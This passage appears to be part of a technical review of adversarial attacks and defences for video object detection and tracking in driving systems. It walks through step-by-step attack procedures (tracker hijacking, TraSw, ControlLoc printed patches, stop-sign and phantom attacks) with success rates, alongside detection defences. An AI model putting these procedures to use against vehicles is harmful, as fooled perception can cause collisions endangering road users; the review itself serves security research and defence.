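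AdvIT succeeds here because it runs the model again on warped pixels. The attacks computed a separate perturbation for each frame, and each perturbation depends on a precise pattern. Warping shifts and blends pixel values, which probably breaks the pattern, much as shuffling rows and columns did in the original DAG experiments. The model then labels the pseudo frame more or less correctly, and these labels differ from its output on the current frame.

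This explanation also suggests that a smooth perturbation may survive the warping, because it hardly changes when it moves by a pixel or two. A perturbation that the attacker designs to follow the motion may survive too. *Hiding Faces in Plain Sight* (2024), which disrupts face detection to protect people from deepfakes, computes a perturbation on one frame and uses optical flow to carry it to neighboring frames.

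Later tests on video classifiers confirm the weakness. In *Correction-based Defense Against Adversarial Video Attacks via Discretization-Enhanced Video Compressive Sensing*, Song, Cong and colleagues (2024) tested AdvIT against three newer attacks, two of them in both targeted and untargeted form. One adds smooth procedural noise, another changes the visual style of the whole video, and the third builds its perturbation from simple geometric transformations. AdvIT detected only 9.2 to 31.2% of the attacked videos, depending on the attack, classifier and dataset. Song and colleagues attribute the low rates to the attacks' consistency over time, and say the rates agree with earlier findings.

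Their results do not directly contradict the high AUC values, because Song and colleagues used a fixed threshold, a different flow estimator and whole-clip labels. They were also comparing AdvIT with a defence of their own. A lower threshold would have caught more attacks but also caused more false alarms. Still, a check that misses at least two-thirds of the attacked videos gives little protection, and it has not been tested against newer attacks on masks and boxes.

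Abrupt changes in a clean video cause false alarms. After a cut to another camera, no earlier frame contains the current scene, so the flow has nothing correct to match, the pseudo frame is meaningless, and the model's outputs disagree. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a bus has the same effect on a smaller scale. Switching the check off after a cut would avoid the false alarm, but attackers would then know when to attack.

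Xiao and colleagues varied the quality of the pseudo frames. Adding noise to the flow raised the frames' pixel error from about 0.05 to 0.16 for segmentation, and the detection rate stayed at 100%. But random noise spreads the error over the whole frame, while a newly visible pedestrian concentrates it on the object that matters most. Song and colleagues measured false alarms on 3.2% and 4.1% of clean videos in two collections of human activity videos. If a camera at 30 frames per second made one such decision for every 16 frames, a rate of 3.2% would mean a false alarm about every 17 seconds.

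The check is also slow. Xiao and colleagues report that it takes 0.03 to 0.4 seconds and call this real time, but 0.4 seconds is 12 frames at 30 frames per second. In tests by Song and colleagues, AdvIT raised the processing time for one video from 6 to 434 milliseconds on one classifier.

### Cheaper checks

Comparing outputs without building pseudo frames takes much less computation. *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) compares all 25,200 candidate boxes of a YOLOv5 detector with those from half a second earlier. The mean squared difference averaged 25.5 (standard deviation 6.2) between two clean frames and 46.9 (standard deviation 4.7) when one frame contained a patch that made objects vanish. If both follow a normal distribution, a threshold of 37 would flag about 3% of clean frames and miss about 2% of patched ones. A false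 alarm only adds time, because it triggers a slower search for the patch.

The comparison works when a patch comes into view. Half a second later both frames contain the patch, so the difference may fall back to normal unless the system has already masked the patch.

Jia, Wei and Cao (2019), in *Identifying and Resisting Adversarial Videos Using Temporal Consistency*, need only a label for each frame. They take a classifier for activities, remove the connections that pass information between frames, and count the frames whose label differs from both neighbours. Dividing by the number of frames $T$ gives an index. With $f(n)$ as the label of frame $n$, it is

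$$\alpha = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{n} \big[f(n-1) \ne f(n) \;\text{ and }\; f(n+1) \ne f(n)\big].$$

A low value indicates a clean video, a medium value indicates an attack on a few frames, and a high value indicates an attack on all of them. If only a few frames are attacked, Jia and colleagues rebuild them from patches of clean neighbouring frames. If all frames are attacked, there are no clean neighbours to use, so they pass each frame through a denoising network.

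The index detects isolated errors but misses errors that last two or more frames. In a 40-frame video, one frame labelled "lunges" among frames labelled "bench press" adds 1/40 to the index. Two successive frames labelled "lunges" add nothing, because each matches a neighbour. Computing the index also requires the next frame's label, so a live system at 30 frames per second would identify a bad frame at least 33 milliseconds after acting on it.

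## From 2019: attacks on a detector followed by a tracker

A tracker links the detector's boxes across frames into tracks, which self-driving systems use to plan around other vehicles. It ignores objects that appear too briefly and fills short gaps in the detections, so an attack can fool the detector without changing the tracks. But to link the boxes, the tracker has to store the position and velocity of every object it follows, and an attacker who corrupts this stored information can cause errors on frames they never altered.

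### How detections become tracks

The most common design, tracking by detection, runs a detector on each frame separately and then links the boxes. Most such trackers update each track with a Kalman filter, a method for combining a prediction with a noisy measurement. Let $p_{t-1}$ and $v_{t-1}$ be an object's position and velocity after the previous frame, and $z_t$ the position of the matching box in the current frame. For one coordinate, in simplified form, the filter computes

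$$\hat p_t = p_{t-1} + v_{t-1}, \qquad p_t = \hat p_t + a\,(z_t - \hat p_t), \qquad v_t = v_{t-1} + b\,(z_t - \hat p_t).$$

The first equation predicts the object's position, and the other two correct the position and velocity by a share of the error. Suppose a car is at pixel 400 and moves 10 pixels to the right per frame. The filter predicts 410, but the detector reports 414. With $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.3$, the new position is 412.4 and the new velocity is 11.2. The filter derives $a$ and $b$ from a setting called the measurement noise covariance. If developers set it high because their detector is unreliable, $a$ and $b$ shrink and the filter relies more on its prediction.

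To match boxes with tracks, the tracker measures the overlap (IoU) between every predicted box and every detected box. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the pairing with the best total overlap, and the tracker rejects any pair whose overlap is below a threshold.

The tracker creates a track only after detecting an object on $H$ successive frames, and deletes a track only after $R$ successive frames without a match. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) cites a recommended setting of 0.2 seconds for $H$ and 2 seconds for $R$, which is 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames per second.

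With these settings, a short detection failure hardly matters. If the detector misses a pedestrian for ten frames, the filter moves the track forward at its last velocity. When the detection returns near the predicted position, the tracker matches it to the existing track, which continues. A false box that appears on only five frames never becomes a track.

An attacker who only hides an object must therefore succeed on 60 frames in a row to delete its track. Jia, Lu and colleagues express this as a required success rate of 98.3%, or 59 frames out of 60, and they knew of no attack on detectors that came close. The true requirement is stricter, because an attack that works on 98.3% of frames has a 36% chance of succeeding 60 times in a row if failures occur independently.

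### Tracker hijacking

Jia, Lu and colleagues developed tracker hijacking, an attack that exploits the filter's corrections. It removes the true box and adds a false one slightly to the side. The false box still overlaps the prediction enough to match, so the filter treats the displacement as real movement and gives the track a false velocity. Once the track has moved far enough away, the true box no longer matches it.

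The overlap threshold limits how far the attacker can displace the box. Two boxes of width $w$ and equal height, one shifted sideways by $d$, share a strip of width $w-d$ and together cover a width of $w+d$. Therefore

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{w-d}{w+d} \ge \tau \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d \le w\,\frac{1-\tau}{1+\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is the threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, the attacker can shift a box 100 pixels wide by about 54 pixels, more than half its width.

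The attack perturbs only a small patch on the back of the target vehicle, and proceeds frame by frame:

1. Check whether the target's true box would still match its track. If not, stop, because the hijacking has succeeded.
2. Find the largest displacement in the wanted direction that still matches the track and keeps the false box close to the patch.
3. Optimise the patch to minimise $L_1 + \lambda L_2$, where $L_1$ removes the true box, $L_2$ creates the false one, and $\lambda$ sets their balance.
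4. Update the tracker with the detector's new output and move to the next frame.

The attack needs the false box only on the first perturbed frame. After that, $\lambda$ can be zero, since removing the true box lets the filter continue at the false velocity. The example below uses the shares and threshold from above. The car stays at position 0 in the image, and its box is 100 pixels wide.

| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
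|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | box displaced by 50 | box removed | none |
| Predicted position | 0 | 45 | 60 |
| Detected position | 50 | none | 0 |
| Overlap with the prediction | 0.33 | none | 0.25 |
| Position after the update | 30 | 45 | 60 |
| Velocity after the update | 15 | 15 | 15 |

On frame 3 the detector finds the car in the right place again, but the detected box overlaps the track's predicted box by only 0.25, too little for a match. Perturbing frame 1 alone would have failed, because the true box on frame 2 would have overlapped the prediction by 0.38, enough to match and pull the track back.

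In this example, only frames 1 and 2 are perturbed, and the detector's output is wrong only on those two. But the false track continues for about 60 frames, or two seconds at 30 frames per second, and drifts about 900 pixels before the tracker deletes it.

The car itself is missing from the tracks for about six frames, until the tracker has detected it often enough to create a new track. The largest errors therefore occur in clean frames.

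Jia, Lu and colleagues describe two uses of such an attack. In a "move-in" attack, the track of a parked car drifts into the road, and the vehicle behind may brake for an obstacle that isn't there. In a "move-out" attack, the track of the car ahead drifts off the road, and the real car has no track for 200 milliseconds.

The tests used ten clips of each kind, picked by hand from 100 random clips in Berkeley Deep Drive, a dashcam dataset. The detector was YOLOv3. An attack succeeded if the target's true box matched no existing track once the attack had stopped. Attacks needed two to three successive frames on average, and with three the success rate was nearly 100%. Attacks that only hid the vehicle succeeded at most 25% of the time unless they lasted for all $R$ frames. They sometimes succeeded sooner because the camera vehicle turned while the target was hidden, which made the tracker's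 prediction wrong.

One frame was enough for the attack to succeed in 50% of clips with a noise setting of 0.1 and in 30% with a setting of 0.01. Move-in attacks needed fewer frames than move-out attacks. A parked car already moves outwards in the image as the camera passes it, so a false velocity towards the road differs more from its real one.

The figure of nearly 100% is conditional on the patch fooling the detector on all three frames. It measures how easily the tracker fails once the attacker controls the boxes, not how hard it is to produce a box at exactly the right place.

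### Swapping two people

A hijacked track eventually expires because no detection matches it. If an attacker instead makes two tracks swap objects, both keep matching real people and neither expires. The TraSw attack does this to pedestrians whose boxes overlap. *Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tests it on ByteTrack, which matches boxes by position, and FairMOT, which also compares appearance using 512 numbers that the network extracts for each person.

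FairMOT stores an appearance $a_t$ for each track and updates it with the features $f_t$ of the matching person:

$$a_t = \alpha\, a_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\, f_t.$$

This lets the track adapt when a person turns round or walks into shade, but it also makes a swap permanent. If $\alpha$ is 0.9, 65% of the stored appearance comes from the wrong person ten frames after a swap. In one example, Lin and colleagues perturbed two frames, and the swap lasted until the end of the video.

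TraSw combines two losses. The first makes the features of each of two people resemble the other's track and differ from their own. The second moves the centre of each person's detected box towards the other track's predicted position, one grid cell at a time. ByteTrack does not store appearance features, so only the second loss applies to it. The attack starts only when a track is at least ten frames old and another person's box overlaps the target's by more than 0.2. In most of the footage, about 80% of people met the overlap condition at some point, and in crowds about 90% did.

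The table gives success rates on two collections of pedestrian videos, with at most 20 perturbed frames. MOT20 shows denser crowds than MOT17.

| Tracker and videos | Hiding the person | Tracker hijacking | TraSw |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairMOT, MOT17 | 82.8% | 79.2% | 91.0% |
| FairMOT, MOT20 | 84.0% | 84.0% | 96.5% |
| ByteTrack, MOT17 | 70.4% | 67.5% | 91.1% |
| ByteTrack, MOT20 | 61.9% | 58.7% | 94.8% |

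Successful TraSw attacks perturbed 3.5 to 4.7 frames on average, a range that includes tests on a third video collection. On FairMOT, perturbing a single frame was enough for only 14 to 19% of targets. The abstract's claim of over 95% success holds for only one of the six combinations of tracker and video collection, FairMOT on MOT20.

Hiding the person worked far more often here than in the driving tests. The overlap condition probably explains much of the difference. When the target's box disappears in a crowd, the tracker may match a neighbour's box to the target's track, so hiding one person can accidentally cause a swap.

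Lin and colleagues also found that failed attempts help later ones. When they left the perturbation in frames where the swap had not yet succeeded, the success rate on the third collection rose from 87.2% to 93.3%. A failed attempt still changes the positions and features that the tracker stores, so the next attempt starts from a track that is already partly wrong.

The success rate on MOT17 fell from 91.0 to 81.2% without the loss on positions, but only to 90.0% without the loss on appearance. FairMOT's appearance features therefore gave little protection when people were close together, which is when a tracker needs them most. Lin and colleagues note that a tracker working on stored footage could use later frames to repair a swap, which a live system can't do.

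### Attacks on newer trackers

*Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (2025) describes an attack in which the attacker walks or drives along a computed path that makes the tracker give their identity number to someone else. The attack alters no pixels, and the detector works correctly throughout. When the attacker had no access to the trackers, the identity was transferred in 5% of attempts on BoT-SORT and never on StrongSORT. The attacker's own identity number changed more often, in 80% of attempts on BoT-SORT and 60% on StrongSORT. The trackers predict positions with a Kalman filter, which assumes steady motion, so abrupt turns put the attacker far from the predicted position.

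This result is strong if the attacker only wants to break their own track, but weak if they want to pass their identity to a chosen person. It also means a perfectly robust detector would not make these trackers secure.

*Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) describes an attack on trackers that have no separate matching step. The attack manipulates queries, the sets of numbers that these trackers carry from frame to frame for each object. The paper cites two earlier attacks on trackers that do match boxes. F&F makes the detector miss real objects and report false ones. BankTweak, by Shin, Kang and colleagues (2025), manipulates the feature banks in which a tracker stores each object's appearance.

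### ControlLoc: hijacking with a printed patch

Because hijacking needs only a few successful frames, it suits printed patches, which work only from some distances and angles. Suppose a patch produces the wanted output on half of all frames, at random. It has practically no chance of succeeding on 60 frames in a row, but a 91% chance of succeeding on three in a row within one second of video at 30 frames per second.

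*ControlLoc* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) first repeated the 2019 attack with the tracker from Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. The attack hijacked tracks in only 24.8% of cases on three detectors and 8.3% on a fourth, YOLOX. These rates count failures to make the detector output the displaced box, whereas the 2019 figure assumes that this step succeeds. When $\lambda$ was low, the true box vanished and no false one replaced it, and when $\lambda$ was high, the true box stayed or several boxes appeared.

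Ma and colleagues attribute this to the two goals interfering with each other. The displaced box starts with very low confidence and so has a weak gradient, which the loss on its position and shape easily outweighs. ControlLoc works on one goal at a time:

1. Find the part of the car's rear where a patch of the given size has the most influence on the detector.
2. Slide the true box in the wanted direction, and take the last position that still overlaps the original enough to match.
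3. Run the detector. If the true box is still present or the displaced one is missing, adjust only the confidence scores.
4. Otherwise, adjust only the displaced box's position and shape.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 under random shifts, rotations and colour changes, so that the printed patch works in varied conditions.

The attacker needs the detector's weights but not the tracker's code, because trackers use similar overlap thresholds. In a comparison with 1,000 updates per attack, the success rate was 85% with positions chosen in the first step and 20% with random positions on the car's rear.

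Ma and colleagues tested ControlLoc on four detectors with four trackers, using clips from Berkeley Deep Drive and KITTI, another driving dataset. The patch covered 12% of the target vehicle on average. The attack succeeded in 98.1% of cases and needed 2.8 frames on average. Its success rate was lowest against Apollo's tracker, at 96.9%.

They then printed patches 74 centimetres square and fixed them to the back of a car in a parking structure. The attack succeeded in 31 of 40 videos (77.5%), and worked better on the sunlit roof (85%) than inside (70%). Ma and colleagues also fed track positions based on the parking tests into Apollo, running in a simulator. The hijacked tracks caused a collision or an unnecessary emergency stop in 81.3% of runs. These runs tested Apollo's response to hijacked tracks but did not test the patch again.

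Unlike the digital attack, a printed patch stays in view after the first few frames, so the attacker can't choose which frames to perturb. Ma and colleagues did not study how conspicuous the patch is, but a square of that size on the back of a car is easy to see.

### Waiting for three suspicious frames

Li and Velipasalar (2020), in *Weighted Average Precision*, designed a check for attacks based on how trackers work. Adversarial perturbations are often fragile, so the system slightly reduces a frame's colour depth, for example from eight bits per value to seven, and runs the detector on both versions. A large difference between the outputs suggests an attack.

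Ordinary mAP is a poor measure of this difference, because small, distant boxes appear and disappear even on clean frames, and mAP counts them as much as large ones. Li and Velipasalar's measure gives larger boxes more weight and includes changes in confidence. Since a tracker ignores brief errors, their temporal version raises an alarm only when the difference exceeds a threshold for three frames in a row.

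Against a strong gradient-based attack, the check was 67.6% accurate with mAP on single frames, 72.1% with the new measure on single frames, and 85.4% with the new measure on three frames. The benefit of using three frames is uncertain because another set of results in the same paper, apparently with the same settings, gives about 84% for the new measure on single frames. That would reduce the gain to less than two percentage points.

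The printed rule is also probably mistaken. It multiplies three signs, each +1 for a suspicious frame and −1 for a normal one, so one suspicious frame and two normal ones also give +1 and would raise an alarm. Li and Velipasalar presumably meant to multiply ones and zeros.

Even when corrected, the rule would let many tracker hijacking attacks finish before it raised an alarm. Li and Velipasalar chose three frames because of the results on tracker hijacking, but three frames were enough for nearly every attack to succeed. Many needed only one or two, and the example in the table above needed two. Li and Velipasalar did not test an attacker who knows about the check, and argue only that their measure should still do better than mAP.

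### Checking whether an object moves like its class

*That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) presents PercepGuard, which detects attacks from objects' tracks rather than from pixels. A recurrent network predicts an object's class using only the position, height and width of its box on each frame, and the system raises an alarm if the predicted class differs from the detector's. For example, a car that the detector misclassifies as a person still has a wide box and keeps pace with traffic. Because PercepGuard doesn't use the pixels, it doesn't depend on how the attacker altered the frame, unlike checks based on optical flow.

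On real driving footage, PercepGuard raised false alarms on 5% of objects. It caught at least 99.6% of attacks that made a car be detected as a person when the attacker did not know about the check. Man and colleagues also tested attackers who knew PercepGuard's weights and optimised the patch to fool both networks, for example by making the car's box tall and narrow. In simulated footage, they tested a version of PercepGuard that also receives the camera vehicle's speed and the object's relative speed. The table gives the results against these informed attackers. Images measured 416 by 416 pixels.

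| What the attacker alters | Without speeds | With speeds |
|---|---|---|
| Patch of 20 × 20 pixels | 98.7% | not tested |
| Patch of 40 × 40 pixels | 90.3% | not tested |
| Patch of 60 × 60 pixels | 85.7% | 99.4% |
| The same patch and the speed sensor | not applicable | 85.3% |
| The same patch, the speed sensor and the lidar | not applicable | 72.7% |
| More than half of the image | 42.4% | 96.9% |

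The largest patch covers only 2% of the image but can hide the back of most cars in the footage. Speed data help because a person cannot keep a constant distance from a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour. An attacker can narrow a box but can't easily move it far from the vehicle that carries the patch. If the attacker can alter most of the image, the version without speeds misses more than half of the attacks.

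Man and colleagues also displayed patches with a monitor or projector while driving, and detected 43 of 45 attacks. Both misses occurred at about 3 kilometres per hour, a normal speed for a pedestrian. They state that the check needs only five frames, or 0.17 seconds at 30 frames per second. But the footage in their main tests had five frames per second, so five frames covered about a second of movement. Objects move much less in 0.17 seconds, so the check may be less accurate at 30 frames per second.

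These experiments cover only attacks that cause an object to be misclassified. Man and colleagues suggest that PercepGuard could also detect hijacked tracks, because hijacking disturbs an object's motion, but this is doubtful for the attacks described above. PercepGuard checks whether an object's motion fits its class. A hijacked car keeps the class "car", its box keeps roughly the right shape, and its false path fits the class because it looks like a car changing lanes or pulling out.

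*VOGUES* addresses attacks on trackers more directly. It estimates an object's components separately from the detector and tracker, and uses a recurrent network to check that they behave consistently over time. It detected 96.78% of attacks on average, with false alarms in 3.29% of cases. Attackers who knew about it needed perturbations 30 times stronger than those in earlier attacks on trackers. This is a serious obstacle to hiding an attack in a video file, but a smaller one to using a printed patch, which is visible anyway.

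## 2017 to 2026: moving cameras and complete driving systems

Most of the attacks described so far alter a video file, so the model receives the perturbation exactly as the attacker computed it. With a printed pattern, the camera records the perturbation from changing distances and angles. Since 2017, researchers have disagreed about whether adversarial patterns still work under these conditions, and whether the errors they cause change what a vehicle does.

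### Do printed attacks survive a moving camera?

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) concluded in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that the attacks of the time mostly failed when the perturbed images were printed and photographed. They perturbed 100 photographs of stop signs so that the YOLO detector would miss the sign, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. The prints were smaller than real signs, so these distances correspond to a few metres on the road. The perturbations were large, with a limit of 51/255 for the fast gradient sign method, more than six times the 8/255 common in digital attacks.

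| Printed sign | Detected at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 65% | 28% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 57% | 29% |
| Iterative version, similar to PGD | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS, an older optimisation method | 34% | 33% |

At 0.5 metres the iterative attack more than halved the detection rate, but at 1.5 metres it had almost no effect. Lu and colleagues explain that the fine detail in the attack's perturbations disappears when the sign is small in the image. Perturbations they computed on a traffic-sign classifier were coarser, and one worked better from farther away. It cut the detection rate from 67% to 47% at 0.5 metres and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres.

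Lu and colleagues also attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The detector processed two frames per second. It mistook one perturbed sign for a sports ball in two frames and detected it correctly in the others. They attributed the mistakes to ordinary detector error and argue that a majority vote over recent frames would be enough to identify the sign correctly.

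The experiment was a weak test of what an attacker could achieve. The detector found only 28% of the clean prints at 1.5 metres, so the attacks had few detections to remove. Lu and colleagues also concede that their attack needlessly targeted parts of the detector's output unrelated to stop signs. Most importantly, they optimised each perturbation for a single view. They ended by asking whether anyone could make an adversarial example that works under most viewing conditions.

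Athalye and colleagues did so for classifiers in the same month, in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017). Their method, Expectation Over Transformation (EOT), minimises the average loss over a whole range of views:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\, L\big(f(t(x+\delta)),\, y^*\big) \big].$$

Here $T$ is a collection of transformations, such as changes in distance, angle and lighting, and $t$ is one of them. Suppose a detailed pattern has a loss of 0.1 at one distance and 5 at four others, while a coarse pattern has a loss of 1 at all five. An attack optimised only for the first distance would favour the detailed pattern, but EOT favours the coarse one because its average loss is 1, compared with 4.02 for the detailed pattern.

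The best-known result is a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle from most angles, according to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019). A classifier doesn't have to find the object first, so the turtle did not show whether detectors could be fooled in the same way. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) partly answered their own question five months after their first paper, which they wrote with a fourth author. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* describes patterns that fooled Faster R-CNN and YOLO across video sequences and also worked as physical objects, although the perturbations had to be large.

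Stop signs became the usual target. Three attacks recur in later tests: RP2 (2018), SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). For *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Wang, Luo and colleagues printed full-size signs for all three and filmed them from the driving lane at distances of 4 to 45 metres. The share of frames in which the detector missed the sign, averaged over distance, was 71.2% for RP2 on YOLOv2, about 53% for both SIB and FTE on YOLOv3, 41.0% for FTE on YOLOv5 and 5.2% for SIB on Faster R-CNN.

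These averages overstate the attacks' effect because they count every missed sign as a success. YOLOv2 never detected even the clean sign beyond 20 metres. By the same measure, the clean sign would have a 66% attack success rate on YOLOv2, so RP2 added only about five percentage points.

### From missed frames to missed stops

Wang and colleagues then tested whether the missed detections would make a car run the stop sign. They fed the detection rates from their footage into a driving simulator. If a detector had missed the sign on 60% of frames at some distance, the simulator randomly dropped 60% of the detections at that distance. The simulated car used a Kalman-filter tracker, the planner from Baidu's Apollo and standard controllers. They ran the simulation ten times each at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour (40, 48 and 56 km/h).

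None of the five combinations of attack and detector caused a single violation. The reason lies in which frames each attack affected. A car travelling at speed $v$ that can slow down at a rate $a$ needs a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At 35 miles per hour and 6 metres per second squared, this is about 20 metres. The attack has to keep the sign out of the tracks until the car is closer than that, and errors on later frames make no difference because the car can no longer stop in time. The next table gives the share of frames on which YOLOv5 detected the sign.

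| Distance | Clean sign | Original FTE | Redesigned FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35–40 m | 25.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 30–35 m | 52.3% | 3.9% | 0% |
| 25–30 m | 89.4% | 48.4% | 0.3% |
| 20–25 m | 98.7% | 88.2% | 6.6% |
| 15–20 m | 100% | 99.7% | 52.8% |
| 10–15 m | 100% | 100% | 95.7% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The original attack hid the sign well beyond 30 metres but failed on most frames between 25 and 20 metres, so the tracker had time to pick up the sign before the car had to brake.

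The redesigned version comes from SysAdv, in which Wang and colleagues concentrated the optimisation on the distances that decide whether the car stops, so they chose frames by distance. The pattern is visible throughout the approach, but it needs to work only on the frames before the last braking point. With FTE on YOLOv5, the car now ran the stop sign in 100% of trials at 35 miles per hour, 80% at 30 and, after a further adjustment to the pattern, 10% at 25. A slower car needs less distance to stop, so it has more chances to detect the sign. Across all the combinations they report, the average violation rate rose from zero to about 72%.

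The original result of no violations depends on the settings. When Wang and colleagues reduced the braking to 3.4 metres per second squared, the unmodified FTE attack caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracking parameters and in 50% with those of Autoware, another open-source driving system. At that braking rate, the car needs 36 metres to stop, by the formula above. YOLOv5 detects even a clean sign on only a quarter of frames at that distance, so the weak detector may account for some of the violations.

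Older attacks on pedestrian detection worked better than older attacks on stop sign detection. A published T-shirt pattern caused collisions in an average of 47% of simulated runs, and the redesign raised this to 82%.

The simulation probably underestimates the attacks in one respect, because it drops each detection independently. Successive frames look alike, so real failures tend to come in runs, and a tracker deletes an object only after a run of missed detections. If a detector independently misses an object in half of all frames, the chance that it misses the object in six particular frames in a row is 1.6%. The chance is higher when failures come in runs.

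The simulated car also had no driver. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023) covers systems that keep a set distance from the car ahead, and emphasises the role of human drivers and basic safety mechanisms in preventing attacks. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) likewise evaluates a widely used system together with simulated safety mechanisms, rather than its detector alone.

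### Commercial cars that remember a sign

Researchers have claimed successful attacks on real cars since at least 2019. That year, in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis and colleagues reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition. They called this the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system.

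Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, ran a broader test on four cars from model years 2023 and 2024. They had no access to the cars' software, so they computed RP2, SIB and FTE patterns on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN and relied on the patterns transferring to the cars. They drove each car past the altered signs at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a parking structure, on sunny afternoons. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

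Of 30 combinations of attack, substitute model, sign and car, 28 failed in all three runs and two succeeded in all three. Both successful combinations hid a stop sign from the same car, which still recognised every altered speed-limit sign. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between academic models in the original papers. FTE, which was reported in its original paper to work on a commercial car, failed on all four cars.

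One possible reason is that most of these cars keep detected signs in memory. Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. A typical tracker drops an object within about three seconds of losing sight of it, but these systems keep the sign until the car has passed its position.

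Memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to add a false one. Suppose a car has $n$ separate opportunities to detect a sign during its approach, and an attack succeeds on each with probability $p$. If the outcomes are independent, then

$$P(\text{hiding}) = p^n, \qquad P(\text{adding}) = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

With nine opportunities, an attack that hides the sign 90% of the time succeeds over the whole approach 39% of the time, while an attack that produces a false sign 10% of the time succeeds in 61% of approaches. When Wang and colleagues recalculated published results with measures that account for memory, some hiding attacks with success rates of roughly 50 to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the model.

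But memory can't explain all the failed attacks on the road. The one car that did not remember signs resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, and both successful attacks were against a car that did remember them. Poor transfer from the substitute models is a simpler explanation for why the attacks failed on the car without memory.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their tests represent at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. They count every car sold by five brands, although they tested only one model each from four of them, so they assume that all of a brand's models use the same system. They also tested each combination in three slow runs in good light, which provides little evidence about driving at 35 miles per hour or in rain.

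### Phantom images

An attacker who wants to add a fake object may need to show it only briefly. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues tested this with "phantoms", which are projected or displayed pictures of objects. They tested three advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS): the Tesla Model X with hardware 2.5, the same model with hardware 3, and the Mobileye 630, which warns the driver.

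In the main demonstration, a stop sign appeared for 125 milliseconds in an advertisement on a digital billboard, and a Tesla on Autopilot stopped in the middle of the road. The Mobileye device issued false notifications in response to similar signs. In other tests, the Tesla braked for a picture of a pedestrian projected onto the road.

Accounts of the shortest effective duration differ. A press report, Vumetric's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* (2020), gives 0.42 seconds for the Tesla and 0.125 seconds for the Mobileye device. The longer figure may be the time needed to fool the Tesla reliably, since the report uses the word "reliably". At 30 frames per second, 0.125 seconds is fewer than four frames and 0.42 seconds is about 13. The work on tracker hijacking recommends that a tracker wait 0.2 seconds before accepting an object, which would filter out the shorter phantom but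 not the longer one.

Phantoms differ from adversarial perturbations because the attacker doesn't compute a gradient or limit the size of a change, and needs no knowledge of the model. A person who noticed the picture would also recognise a stop sign, so the detector identifies the picture correctly. The mistake is treating the picture as a physical object. Adversarial training against small pixel changes would not correct this, because the picture contains no adversarial pattern.

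Nassi and colleagues believe that the Tesla braked because of a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which it acts on what the camera detects even if radar and ultrasonic sensors detect nothing. The policy is reasonable because failing to brake for a real pedestrian usually does more harm than braking unnecessarily. However, a second sensor can prevent the attack only if the system lets it overrule the camera.

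Their countermeasure, GhostBusters, uses only the camera. It combines the results of four small networks, which assess a detected object's reflected light, surroundings, surface and apparent depth. For example, a stop sign in the middle of a hamburger advertisement has implausible surroundings. In the researchers' tests, the method reached a true positive rate of 99.4% with no false positives. False positives could still occur on the road, where a car detects far more objects, and could cause it to ignore a real object.

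The researchers reported their results to both companies. Nassi, Nassi and colleagues (2020) wrote in an earlier version of the paper that attacks of this kind had not yet occurred outside research.

### Two defences that use neighbouring frames

AdvIT, described earlier, compares a frame with previous ones to detect an attack but does not repair the output. A moving car also needs to detect correctly what is in front of it. Themis and ADAV both find a patch, mask it and rerun the detector, using neighbouring frames to reduce computation.

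Themis, by Han and colleagues, relies on the fact that a small patch must produce unusually strong responses in the network to outweigh the rest of the image. The strongest responses in the first layer formed a single cluster in 86% of patched images, while about 80% of clean images had more than three clusters.

1. Find the regions where strong responses cluster.
2. Mask each region in turn and run the model again.
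3. If masking one region changes the result and masking the others does not, treat that region as the patch and keep the result obtained without it.
4. Use optical flow to carry the correction to the frames before the next key frame.

On four collections of still images, patches had reduced the detection rate to between 7 and 23%, and Themis restored it to between 86 and 96%. On the T-shirt videos discussed earlier, Themis raised the mean average precision from 0.03–0.05 to 0.53–0.68, depending on the version.

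Searching every frame would make processing take 3.3 times as long, while searching one frame in ten adds 15 to 29% to the processing time. In simulations of purpose-built hardware, Themis reached about 36 frames per second when the detector ran on every frame and 59 when it reused features from key frames. On a real programmable chip, it reached 22 and 35 frames per second, respectively.

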